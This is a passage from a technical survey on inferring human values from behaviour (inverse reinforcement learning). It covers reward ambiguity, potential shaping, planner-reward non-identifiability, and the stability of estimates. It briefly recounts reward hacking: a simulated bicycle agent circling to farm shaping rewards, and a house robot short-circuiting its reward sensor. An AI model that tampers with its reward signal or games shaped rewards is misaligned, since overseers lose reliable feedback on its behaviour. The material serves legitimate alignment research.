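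Suppose A is a swimming pool and B is the poolside. Three people with different reward functions all choose the pool exactly 80% of the time from either state. The first likes being in the water. In the pool, this person gets an immediate reward of 2.77 whichever action they choose, but staying also secures another 2.77 at the next step, worth 1.39 after discounting. The second cares about the acts themselves and gets 1.39 each time they choose the pool, wherever they are. The third also cares only about acts, but loves diving in, hates climbing out, and is indifferent to the water itself. This person is better off on the side, with a dive still ahead, than in the pool.

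### Potential shaping

The term by which members of the compatible set differ was familiar in reinforcement learning long before this theorem. Designers often give a learning program extra rewards as hints, but these can lead to unintended behaviour. In 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in small circles near the start, because it gained by approaching the goal and lost nothing by riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that *potential shaping* avoids this problem by leaving the optimal policies unchanged. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ is higher nearer the goal, a program that rides away loses the extra reward it gained by approaching.

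Cao and colleagues' formula adds the same kind of term to $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, with $v=-\Phi$ and an average over the possible next states. To see why it has no effect on behaviour, add up the extra rewards along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$:

$$\bigl[v(s_0)-\gamma v(s_1)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[v(s_1)-\gamma v(s_2)\bigr]+\dots=v(s_0)$$

Everything cancels except the value of the starting state, so every path from the same start gets the same bonus. The bonus therefore gives no reason to prefer one path to another.

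The cancellation preserves differences in total reward as well as the best policy. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that the difference between any two policies is the same for every compatible reward function, so an analyst can estimate it without knowing the rewards. In the pool example, for someone who starts in A, always choosing A gives a total reward 2.77 higher than always choosing B, whichever column of the table is right. The totals are 5.55 and 2.77 in the first column, and 0 and −2.77 in the third.

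This agreement holds only when comparing policies from the same starting point. If an assistant can choose where the person starts, the choice depends on $d$, and the policy contains no information about $d$.

### What optimal behaviour leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) classifies the ambiguity under several behavioural models. For noisy rationality, the result matches that of Cao and colleagues, apart from some additional freedom when the reward may also depend on the next state. The same result holds for a variant in which the person chooses noisily now but evaluates the future as if they would act optimally from then on.

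Behaviour narrows down the reward function much less when the person is optimal than when they follow the softmax formula. The observer can again pick any value function. The rewards of the optimal actions must then attain it exactly, while every other action can fall short by any amount. When the person at the pool chooses A 80% of the time, the softmax formula fixes the difference between the two $Q$ values at 1.39. If the person is optimal and always chooses A, the difference could be 0.01 or 1,000.

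The size of that shortfall matters when the best policy isn't available. Suppose climbing out of the pool has a reward of −1, staying on the side has a reward of −100, and everything else has a reward of 0. Always choosing the pool is optimal, and it remains optimal if the two negative rewards are swapped. Now suppose a machine acting for this person must either move at every step or stay put at every step, and is equally likely to start in the pool or on the side. Over two steps, its average total reward is −1 if it moves and −100 if it stays put. Swapping the rewards reverses these totals. Optimal behaviour is the same in both cases, so the machine can't tell from observing it whether to move or stay put.

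Skalse and Abate prove that in every world except one with a single state and two actions, there are reward functions that share all their optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. They assume that an optimal person sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. If the person habitually ignores some of these actions, the observer cannot always recover even the set of optimal policies.

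Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfect behaviour because how often a person takes the second-best action indicates how much worse it is than the best one. Under the noisily rational model, the policy determines the person's complete ranking of policies in the same environment. These conclusions depend on the softmax formula correctly describing the noise.

### When the ambiguity changes a decision

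Some of the remaining freedom is harmless for most purposes. This table sets out what each behavioural model leaves undetermined, and the kind of decision for which it matters:

| Feature of the reward function | Noisily rational | Optimal | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added to every reward | Undetermined | Undetermined | Whether to end the process |
| Scale | Known if the temperature is | Undetermined | Trade-offs between people |
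| Potential shaping | Undetermined | Undetermined | Choices in a changed environment |
| Shortfall of the worse actions | Known, up to scale | Undetermined | Choice among second-best policies |

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change a machine's behaviour as long as every option receives it. It can change behaviour if the machine can end the process and counts whatever comes afterwards as zero. A low enough constant makes every further step a loss, so the machine prefers to end the process, while a high constant makes it give up almost anything else to prolong the process.

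Behaviour also does not separately identify the scale of the rewards and the temperature, as van der Laan and colleagues point out. If the temperature in the pool example were 2, the rewards would have to be twice as large to produce the same 80%. This would not change how the person ranks their own options, but scale matters when rewards are added across people. Suppose a machine adds up the rewards of two housemates to decide how warm to keep the house. Doubling one housemate's rewards doubles that person's influence, and their behaviour does not show whether one of them cares twice as much as the other or is half as erratic.

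Potential shaping is the serious problem, because people usually infer a reward function in order to use it somewhere new. Suppose the pool's owner is considering two renovations. The first would let the person stay in the water permanently. The second would put a net over the pool, so that every dive ends back on the side. Someone who values being in A gets 2.77 at every step from the first renovation, a discounted total of 5.55, and nothing from the second. Someone who values the trip to A gets nothing from the first and 5.55 from the second. For someone who values choosing A, both are worth 2.77. The three reward functions rank all policies in the old pool the same way, but each ranks the two renovations differently.

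This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Their extra term depends on the state that the person actually reaches, so it adjusts when the transitions change. In the pool example, the reward depends only on the state and the action, so the extra term is averaged over next states using the old transitions. After the renovation, that average is out of date and the bonuses no longer cancel.

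Letting the reward depend on the next state introduces a different ambiguity, so it doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and it slips in the same way in the other directions. Its behaviour on this grid depends only on the average reward of the three outcomes of each action. One reward function could give 1 for every step to the right, straight or diagonal, while another gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse these signs for steps to the left and give 0 for steps straight up or down, their averages match for every action. But if the floor dries and the robot stops slipping, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards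 going left.

A change in the discount factor can have the same effect, for example when someone who neglects their own future asks a machine to plan for them more patiently. If the observer learned the reward at a discount factor of $\gamma_1$ and the machine plans with $\gamma_2$, then

$$v(s)-\gamma_1 v(s')=\bigl[v(s)-\gamma_2 v(s')\bigr]+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)\,v(s')$$

The part in brackets cancels along every path, as before, and the remainder acts as a real reward for reaching $s'$. Even if the two discount factors are very close, a large enough $v$ makes the remainder as large as one likes. In the pool example, let $v(\text{A})$ be 1,000 lower than $v(\text{B})$. The rewards are then about −499 for staying in A, −1,000 for leaving it, 501 for moving to A and 0 for staying in B. At a discount factor of 0.5, they produce the same 80% as before. At 0.51, the remainder amounts to a penalty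 of 10 for every choice of A. This is much larger than the 1.39 in A's favour, so a machine that maximizes these rewards at 0.51 will always choose B.

Skalse and Abate generalize these examples. They measure how much two reward functions disagree about the ranking of policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. For any change in the discount factor, the compatible set contains pairs of reward functions whose disagreement in the new setting is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, provided that the person's actions have some effect on where they end up. The same holds for any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, if the reward may depend on the next state. Both results apply to every policy that the observer could have seen.

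These worst cases show that the compatible set contains badly misleading reward functions, but not that a particular method will pick one. The policy perfectly fits a swimmer who gains 501 from every dive and loses 499 from every moment in the water. Nobody would seriously propose that description, but rejecting it requires a criterion that does not come from the policy. The description of a swimmer who likes diving and dislikes climbing out is harder to reject, and the choice between renovations depends on whether it is true.

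### Continuous states and strategic games

The examples so far have a handful of states, but real situations often vary continuously. Cao and colleagues analyse a case where a single number, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, responds to a continuous control. They restrict the reward to a quadratic function of the state and the control, which has six coefficients. The policy is a bell curve whose centre depends linearly on the state, so three numbers describe it. This leaves three degrees of freedom in the reward, only one of which is a constant shift. Without the restriction to quadratics, $v$ could be any function of the car's position, leaving infinitely many degrees of freedom.

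In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend reward identification results from finite tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The ambiguity therefore remains even when the world is not represented by a small table.

Rewards are also harder to infer when the person is responding to someone else. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a noisily rational follower responds to it. The leader wants to infer the follower's rewards so that it can choose a better policy. In one application, wildlife protection, the leader is the rangers and the follower is the poachers. The follower chooses before knowing which action the leader will take, so the response depends only on the follower's average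 reward over the leader's possible actions.

Rangers patrol the north of a park on a randomly chosen half of all days and the south on the others. One poacher gets a reward of −2 for going where the rangers are and 2 for going where they are not. Another gets 0 everywhere. Each half of the park is worth 0 on average to both poachers, so both divide their time equally between north and south. If the rangers start to patrol only the north, the first poacher will go south about 98% of the time, while the second will not change. Each round is a single step, so potential shaping does not explain why the two behaved alike under the random patrols. As on the slippery grid, the observer sees only the effect of the average reward.

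In this small game, the rangers could have distinguished the two poachers by settling on a different patrol from the start. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single policy is enough, and the leader has to vary its policy to learn what it needs to know. If it sticks to one policy, then however many responses it observes, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that its resulting policy falls short of the best one by less than a certain fixed amount.

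## Inferring values when the person's rationality is also unknown

The observer in the previous section knew how the person turned a reward function into behaviour. Real observers do not, and people make systematic mistakes that random noise describes badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. Most people would say she wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But her behaviour also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell these students apart, because that model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

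### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat how a person turns wants into actions as a second unknown. A *planner* $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's skills and biases. Noisy rationality at temperature 1 is one planner, and always picking the worst option is another. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, which only sets their scale. As before, the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

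Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy $\pi$ for every reward function. It therefore returns $\pi$ for any given $R$, so the planner and $R$ together are compatible with $\pi$. In the pool example, someone who loathes water can still choose the pool 80% of the time, if they would do so regardless of what they wanted.

This ambiguity is much worse than that of the previous section, where the policy at least determined how much better one course of action was than another from the same starting point. Watching the person in new environments doesn't necessarily resolve it, because a planner can prescribe a separate behaviour for each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann relate the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In terms of probability, the missing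 premise is a prior over planners. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi|R)=\sum_p P(\pi|R,p)\,P(p)$$

which has no definite value until the observer supplies $P(p)$.

A machine that cannot learn the reward function might still look for a policy that is safe whatever the person wants. The usual yardstick is *regret*, the best total reward available minus the total that the machine's policy achieves. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a limit on how safe such a policy can be. They studied machines with unreliable evidence about reward, such as a house robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower and reads the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to unknown planners. For every policy $\pi$ that the machine could follow,

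$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

so under some reward function the machine does at least half as badly as it is possible to do.

The proof compares a reward function with its negative. Let $R$ be the reward function with the widest gap between the best achievable total $M$ and the worst $m$, and suppose the machine's policy achieves $G$. Its regret under $R$ is $M-G$. Under $-R$ the best and worst outcomes swap, so the regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, the largest regret possible, so at least one is at least half of that. For example, suppose a machine has to put someone either in the pool or beside it, and the person values one at 1 and the other at −1. Choosing wrongly has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever the person prefers, and no other policy has a better worst case.

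In a public review for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer saw little novelty in this part. An unknown planner distorts the evidence about reward in the same way as an unknown sensor fault, so the earlier theorem carries over with little work. The bound also covers the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones. An observer with reason to think some planner-reward pairs are more likely than others could do better on average, and the obvious reason is that some pairs are simpler.

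### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann build three pairs that fit any policy and nobody would accept as a description of a person. Their policies are deterministic, so the pool example needs a small change. Suppose the swimmer spins a wheel with five equal sectors at each step, choosing the pool on four of them and the side on the fifth. If the state includes the result of the spin, the policy is deterministic.

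| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Obeys the wheel and cares about nothing |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for obeying the wheel, 0 otherwise | Wants only to obey the wheel, and always does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for obeying the wheel, 0 otherwise | Hates obeying the wheel, and always does it anyway |

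Like the logarithm recipe from the second section, the greedy pair turns whatever the person does into what the person wants.

The three pairs predict the same behaviour but would lead a machine to treat the swimmer very differently. Under the first, nothing the machine does matters to the swimmer. Under the second, the machine should protect their habit of obeying the wheel, even if a friend would say they are stuck in it. Under the third, the machine should stop them at every step.

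### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Results of this kind usually no longer apply once the observer prefers simpler hypotheses, which is a form of regularization. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of an object. A million sevens have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a million random digits almost always need a program about as long as the digits. A simplicity prior gives more probability to objects with shorter programs, typically halving the probability with each extra bit of program length.

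Changing the programming language changes every complexity by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. A language could even use the single character 0 to stand for the correct planner and reward function. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann require a *reasonable* language, in which a few basic operations have short programs. These include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into a reward function for following it, and negating both halves of a pair. A language is $c$-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most $c$ bits of complexity.

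In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair. This is because the shortest program for the simplest pair can be extended to run the planner on the reward function, which gives the policy. A short addition then turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.

A second proposition negates both the planner and the reward. Let $-p$ be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy $p$ produces for its negative. Then $(-p,-R)$ gives the same policy as $(p,R)$, because the two minus signs cancel, and the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits. In the two-state example, the reward of 1.39 for choosing A fits a noisily rational person. A reward of −1.39 fits the same behaviour if the person takes worse actions exponentially more often, and a machine that adopted this second description would keep the person out of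 the water. Simplicity does not seem to favour either description, since "maximize" is no shorter an instruction than "minimize".

Both propositions are proved, but the paper's title also depends on the assumption that reasonable pairs are more complex than degenerate ones. A *reasonable* pair is one that agrees with human judgement about what the person wants and where they go wrong. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, the propositions would show only that the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of it. With $c = 20$, a prior that halves with each extra bit of complexity could still make the reasonable pair about a million times likelier than each degenerate pair. The reviewer who doubted the theorem's novelty also pointed out that the constant in the submitted draft could be large, and asked for an upper bound. The same reviewer thought the assumption about complexity lacked justification,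 but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score.

Armstrong and Mindermann now present as a conjecture the claim that the reasonable pair is well above the minimum. They argue mainly that this pair has to contain a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. To separate values from errors here, a reasonable pair has to specify how much of each person's bid was due to the number, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they treat the person as never making a mistake or as making the same mistake at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so the policy alone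 cannot determine them. They also cite as evidence the long and unsuccessful search by philosophers and economists for a simple rule that separates values from errors.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair survives even if the measure also counts running time, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slow, since it has to work out the policy once for every action it considers, but the greedy pair and the remaining pair also survive if the planner can read the reward function's source code and find the policy inside it. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could still pass.

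### Whether the argument proves too much

An important objection is that the same reasoning would rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide there. A physical theory also has two parts, the initial conditions of the universe and the laws that turn them into a history. One degenerate theory has an empty initial state and a law that specifies everything that happens. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the simplest program for the history. The arguments for the conjecture also carry over, because the true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history does not (such as what would have happened otherwise), and physicists have not finished finding them.

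The objection exposes a gap, because a degenerate pair has to include a program for the policy, and the shortest such program might work by running the reasonable planner on the reasonable reward function. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, however complex it was. In the conjecture's defence, the reasonable pair generates both the policy and a catalogue of the person's biases, so its program must be long enough for both. But if the shortest program for the policy already contains that catalogue, including it adds almost no length. The defence then depends on nobody having found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour. That is weak evidence, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an object.

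A better reply is that choosing between reward functions that predict the same behaviour can have practical consequences. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but a physicist can use either for predictions with the same results. In contrast, a machine that maximizes one reward function can do great harm according to another that predicts the same behaviour. A comment under the post gives an example. One machine infers that a man drinks coffee only because he can't wake up without it, and helps him drink less. People who try heroin then behave as if they want it, so another machine infers that his not taking heroin is a mistake.

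Besides making predictions, physicists ask what would have happened if something had been different, and the degenerate theories give useless answers. If the law is simply that the actual history happens, then publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. The parallel with inferring values holds in this respect, but the two cases differ in how much evidence is available about each part of the theory. The same laws of physics apply at every moment and in every experiment, so scientists see what they do with many different starting conditions. An observer sees only what a person's planner does with that person's one reward function, and never sees the reward function itself.

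The objection shows that the conjecture is unproved, but it does not affect the result about negation. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all, its negative is almost as simple. An observer therefore needs an assumption from outside the data that people tend to pursue what they value rather than avoid it. This assumption is very weak, and once it is made, simplicity may help the observer choose between explanations. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, always in public, and to ineffective charities. An observer can preserve his stated values by adding a separate excuse for each fact, or can infer that he wants to look generous. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason.

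### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Inferring values requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can deduce these from observation alone. People must already share some of them, because the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. As Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions regret*, almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias rather than a value.

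Asking people what they want does not resolve the ambiguity, because speech is also behaviour and the policy already includes it. When someone says "I should be exercising instead of watching television", an observer who takes the remark as evidence of a mistake has assumed that the speaker is honest and knows their own mind. That assumption may well be right, but the same words also fit a planner under which people systematically misreport their values.

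The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a company shows people an advertisement and they buy the product. One planner-reward pair that fits this behaviour describes rational buyers who want the product, and another describes people whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. A system that assumes rationality will infer the first. Armstrong and Mindermann point out a different danger in assuming irrationality. If people are bad at pursuing their own rewards, a machine that maximizes those rewards does better by making people's decisions for them.

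A normative assumption does not have to be as complicated as the values it identifies. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong imagines a program that searches an agent's source code for one component that assigns a number to each history and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the program finds both, and can confirm that the agent acts on them, it reports the first component as the reward function. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero. This rule is short, yet it can identify a reward function of any length. It will not work for all code, because no program can check such properties in general, and on a human brain it would return zero. Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule that draws on knowledge of how human minds work, and sees no reason it would have to be as complex as the values it extracts.

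The rule works because it uses more than behaviour. An example in the appendix of Armstrong and Mindermann shows how additional information can help. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house, and has to call or fold. If she wants to win money, her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, it estimates her chances from his confident manner and calls if she will probably lose. Both algorithms call in this hand, but someone who read the code could tell them apart. They would have to know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and neurons don't have such labels.

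### Learning the planner from data

The theorem rules out learning a planner without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested whether weak ones would be enough. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they favour simple planners. These assumptions discourage explanations that prescribe an unrelated behaviour for each task, but they do not distinguish a reward function from its negative, so the researchers try two further assumptions, each in a separate method. The first method assumes that the person's reward function is known in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer rewards in the others. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains a neural network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

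The people in the experiment were simulated, so their true rewards were known. They moved through grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One kind of person was optimal and five were biased. Two of these gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one without foreseeing their own temptation and one planning around it. Another looked only a few steps ahead, and the last two were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version. All the learning methods used 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method knew the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The score is the reward that an optimal planner achieves with the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum possible. The table gives averages over the six kinds of people:

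| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards, with no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Assume near-optimality, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer when the observer did not know whether people were noisy, because each fixed assumption did badly on one of the two groups. But the last row shows a drawback of this flexibility. The program in that row used an exact planner, while all the other methods used a neural network that only approximates planning. Even with a slightly wrong model of people, the program scored higher than both learning methods on every kind of person without noise, biased or not. Shah and colleagues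 conclude that machines will need something between learning biases purely from data and assuming particular ones, at least until networks can plan more accurately.

The fifth row illustrates the theorem. With no initial push towards optimality, the program predicted behaviour best but found rewards that were almost worthless. When the walls of the grid moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the same method with the optimal start. An engineer who chose between these two versions by their predictions would have picked the one with worse rewards.

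These results come from small simulated worlds. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant planner very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. The method with known rewards also assumes part of the answer, because somebody has to know what people want in thousands of tasks before the program can learn how they go wrong.

Later methods have mostly restricted the planner to a family with a few adjustable parameters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that fitting the noise level to the person helps, but warns against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) adds a systematic error, so that each demonstrator acts on the true reward plus a personal misperception of it. Behaviour depends only on their sum, so if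 every demonstrator has the same misperception, an observer could include it in the reward function and fit the data equally well. A shared bias therefore can't be distinguished from a value unless some further assumption limits the errors.

Other methods rely on someone's judgement of how competent the demonstrators are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) requires one optimal expert and a known limit on how much worse each of the others performs. Setting that limit is hard without already knowing something about what the experts are trying to achieve. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks people for extra demonstrations in which they attend to features the first ones left unclear. The method treats people as highly rational about those features and much less so about the rest. That is plausible, since they had just been told to attend to those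 features, but the designers chose the rationality levels in advance.

Psychology offers more specific planners. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates people's biases with a model of what they attend to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and memory. Under such a prior, an observer can still infer the goal behind a failed plan, because they expect people to simplify and to stop thinking early. The paper suggests that this prior may avoid the ambiguity that a simplicity prior leaves. It at least excludes the anti-greedy planner, since someone who reliably finds the worst action is not making good use of their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the same idea, but they thought it extremely difficult to apply and worried that it treats human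 goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

The person's beliefs are also unknown. The graduate student was wrong about how long the work would take, and an observer who wants to correct for that mistake has to infer the false belief too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's behaviour only partly identifies its beliefs about the world. It therefore examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given all the beliefs that fit the agent's past behaviour.

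### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that a person's planner stays the same while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a film service whose user is still finding out which genres they like. The user sees how rewarding each choice was, but the service sees only the choices and must re-estimate the user's rewards at every step.

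They consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner may begin badly, but their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. The other kind is noisily rational from the start but acts on estimated rewards, which converge to the true ones. For each learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether the service's average error also shrinks to zero. The answers depend on what the service is trying to get right, and are the same with one state or many:

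| What the observer wants to infer | No-regret learner | Noisy learner with improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The noisily rational policy for the true rewards | Impossible | Conjectured |
| How good every action is | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee for the best action has a simple proof. At each step, the service predicts that the user's last choice is best, so its recommendations repeat the user's choices one step late. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds the user's by at most 1. With several states, it can repeat the last choice made in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

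The impossibility results also rest on a simple case. Suppose the user watches a thriller every evening from the first day. They may like only thrillers, or they may like all genres equally, and either way they have no regret. The two reward functions differ by a fixed amount, so no estimate can be close to both. Under at least one of them, the service's total error grows at a constant rate for as long as it observes the user. The previous section described the same weakness of optimal behaviour, and the learning period does not remove it, because a no-regret learner need not make any informative mistakes.

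The noisy learner's choices do reveal how the options compare. The service counts how often the user has chosen each action and applies the softmax formula in reverse, as if the user had never changed. Early choices based on poor estimates matter less as the record grows. If the user's total error over $T$ choices grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, the service's total error grows roughly as $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so its average error per choice shrinks to zero. The bound is weaker when the user rarely takes some actions, and the temperature must be known.

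With several states, the guarantee covers $Q$ rather than the immediate reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the values of all actions in a state add up to a known number, which fixes the one number per state that the policy leaves undetermined. The result shows that an observer can estimate $Q$ from a person who is still learning, but only once a convention has removed that ambiguity.

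Both models also assume that people's choices move towards what is good for them. That is reasonable for someone exploring films. But if a smoker goes from one cigarette a day to twenty and stays there, an observer using either model will conclude that the smoker has discovered how much they like smoking.

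## How errors in the data or the behavioural model change the inferred values

Hadamard's third condition, stability, requires that a small change in the observed policy cause only a small change in the inferred reward function. This matters because the inference is subject to both sampling error and model error. The observer sees finitely many choices, so sampling error makes the estimated policy differ slightly from the real one. There is also model error if the person does not follow the assumed behavioural model, for example because they discount the future more steeply. More data of the same kind reduce the sampling error but not the model error, so they can make a wrong answer look precise.

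To study stability separately from non-uniqueness, suppose that the reward in the two-state example depends only on the state. The person goes to A with probability $p$ from either state, and only the gap $g=r(\text{A})-r(\text{B})$ affects their behaviour. Since the same options are available from both states, the value function differs between A and B by exactly $g$. The $Q$ values of going to A and going to B therefore differ by $\gamma g$. At temperature 1, this gives

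$$g=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a discount factor of 0.5 and $p=0.8$, the gap is 2.77, which describes the swimmer who likes being in the water.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

An optimal person switches from always choosing B to always choosing A when $g$ crosses zero. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that this jump arises only when the person picks the action with the highest $Q$, because a tiny change in $Q$ can break a tie or reverse a near-tie. The $Q$ values themselves move smoothly. If every reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$, they change by at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots$, or $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Xu uses this sensitivity to ties to explain abrupt changes in language models trained by reinforcement learning. Many answers can be about equally good, so a small penalty for long ones can change a model's behaviour sharply.

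The optimal model is also unstable when used to infer values from choices. If someone chooses A 999 times out of 1,000 and B once, the observer has to conclude that they value A and B exactly equally, because an optimal person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as the other. If the remaining choice had also been A, the data would have fitted any values that put A level with B or above it.

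Noisy rationality removes the jump. Raising $g$ by 1 raises $p$ by at most $\gamma/4$, or 12.5 percentage points in the example. Xu proves that an extra reward for spreading out one's choices has this smoothing effect in general, though it sacrifices some optimality. But when a forward map shrinks differences, inverting it magnifies them, as with the blurred photograph. The inverse here is a logarithm, which becomes steep as the probability of either action approaches zero. It multiplies a small error in $p$ by $1/(\gamma p(1-p))$, which is 12.5 when $p$ is 80%, about 200 at 99% and about 2,000 at 99.9%.

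The table shows the effect on an observer who sees 10,000 choices. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the gap.

| Share of choices for A | Inferred gap | Choices of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.77 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 13.8 | 10 | 0.63 |

The estimate in the last row depends almost entirely on ten choices. If there had happened to be only five, the estimated gap would have been 15.2, and with fifteen it would have been 13.0.

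### Choices that never occur

If the person chooses A 100 times out of 100, the gap in value between A and the alternative has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because a larger gap always makes the record more probable. Someone with a 99% probability of choosing A each time has a 37% chance of producing such a record.

A standard remedy is to add a small number of imaginary choices to each option's count before calculating. Adding one choice to each gives odds of 101 to 1 and a gap of 9.2, while adding a tenth of a choice gives odds of 1,001 to 1 and a gap of 13.8. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference between the estimates comes from the regularizer. More data do not remove this difference if the person always chooses A. After 10,000 choices of A out of 10,000, the two estimates are 18.4 and 23.0, still 4.6 apart. The difference becomes small only once the person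 has chosen B a fair number of times.

This is awkward because the things people never do include some of those they most want to avoid. If a parent has never left a toddler alone beside the pool, the observer has no cases to count. The record shows that the parent cares about this risk, but a machine weighing it against other goals must also estimate how much the parent cares, and the imaginary choices determine that estimate.

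### How quickly sampling error shrinks

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that sampling error is manageable under noisy rationality. They first choose the compatible reward that is smallest in a least-squares sense, which gives them a single target to estimate. Their method then estimates the policy from $N$ consecutive choices, multiplies the policy's logarithm by the temperature, and removes the component due only to potential shaping.

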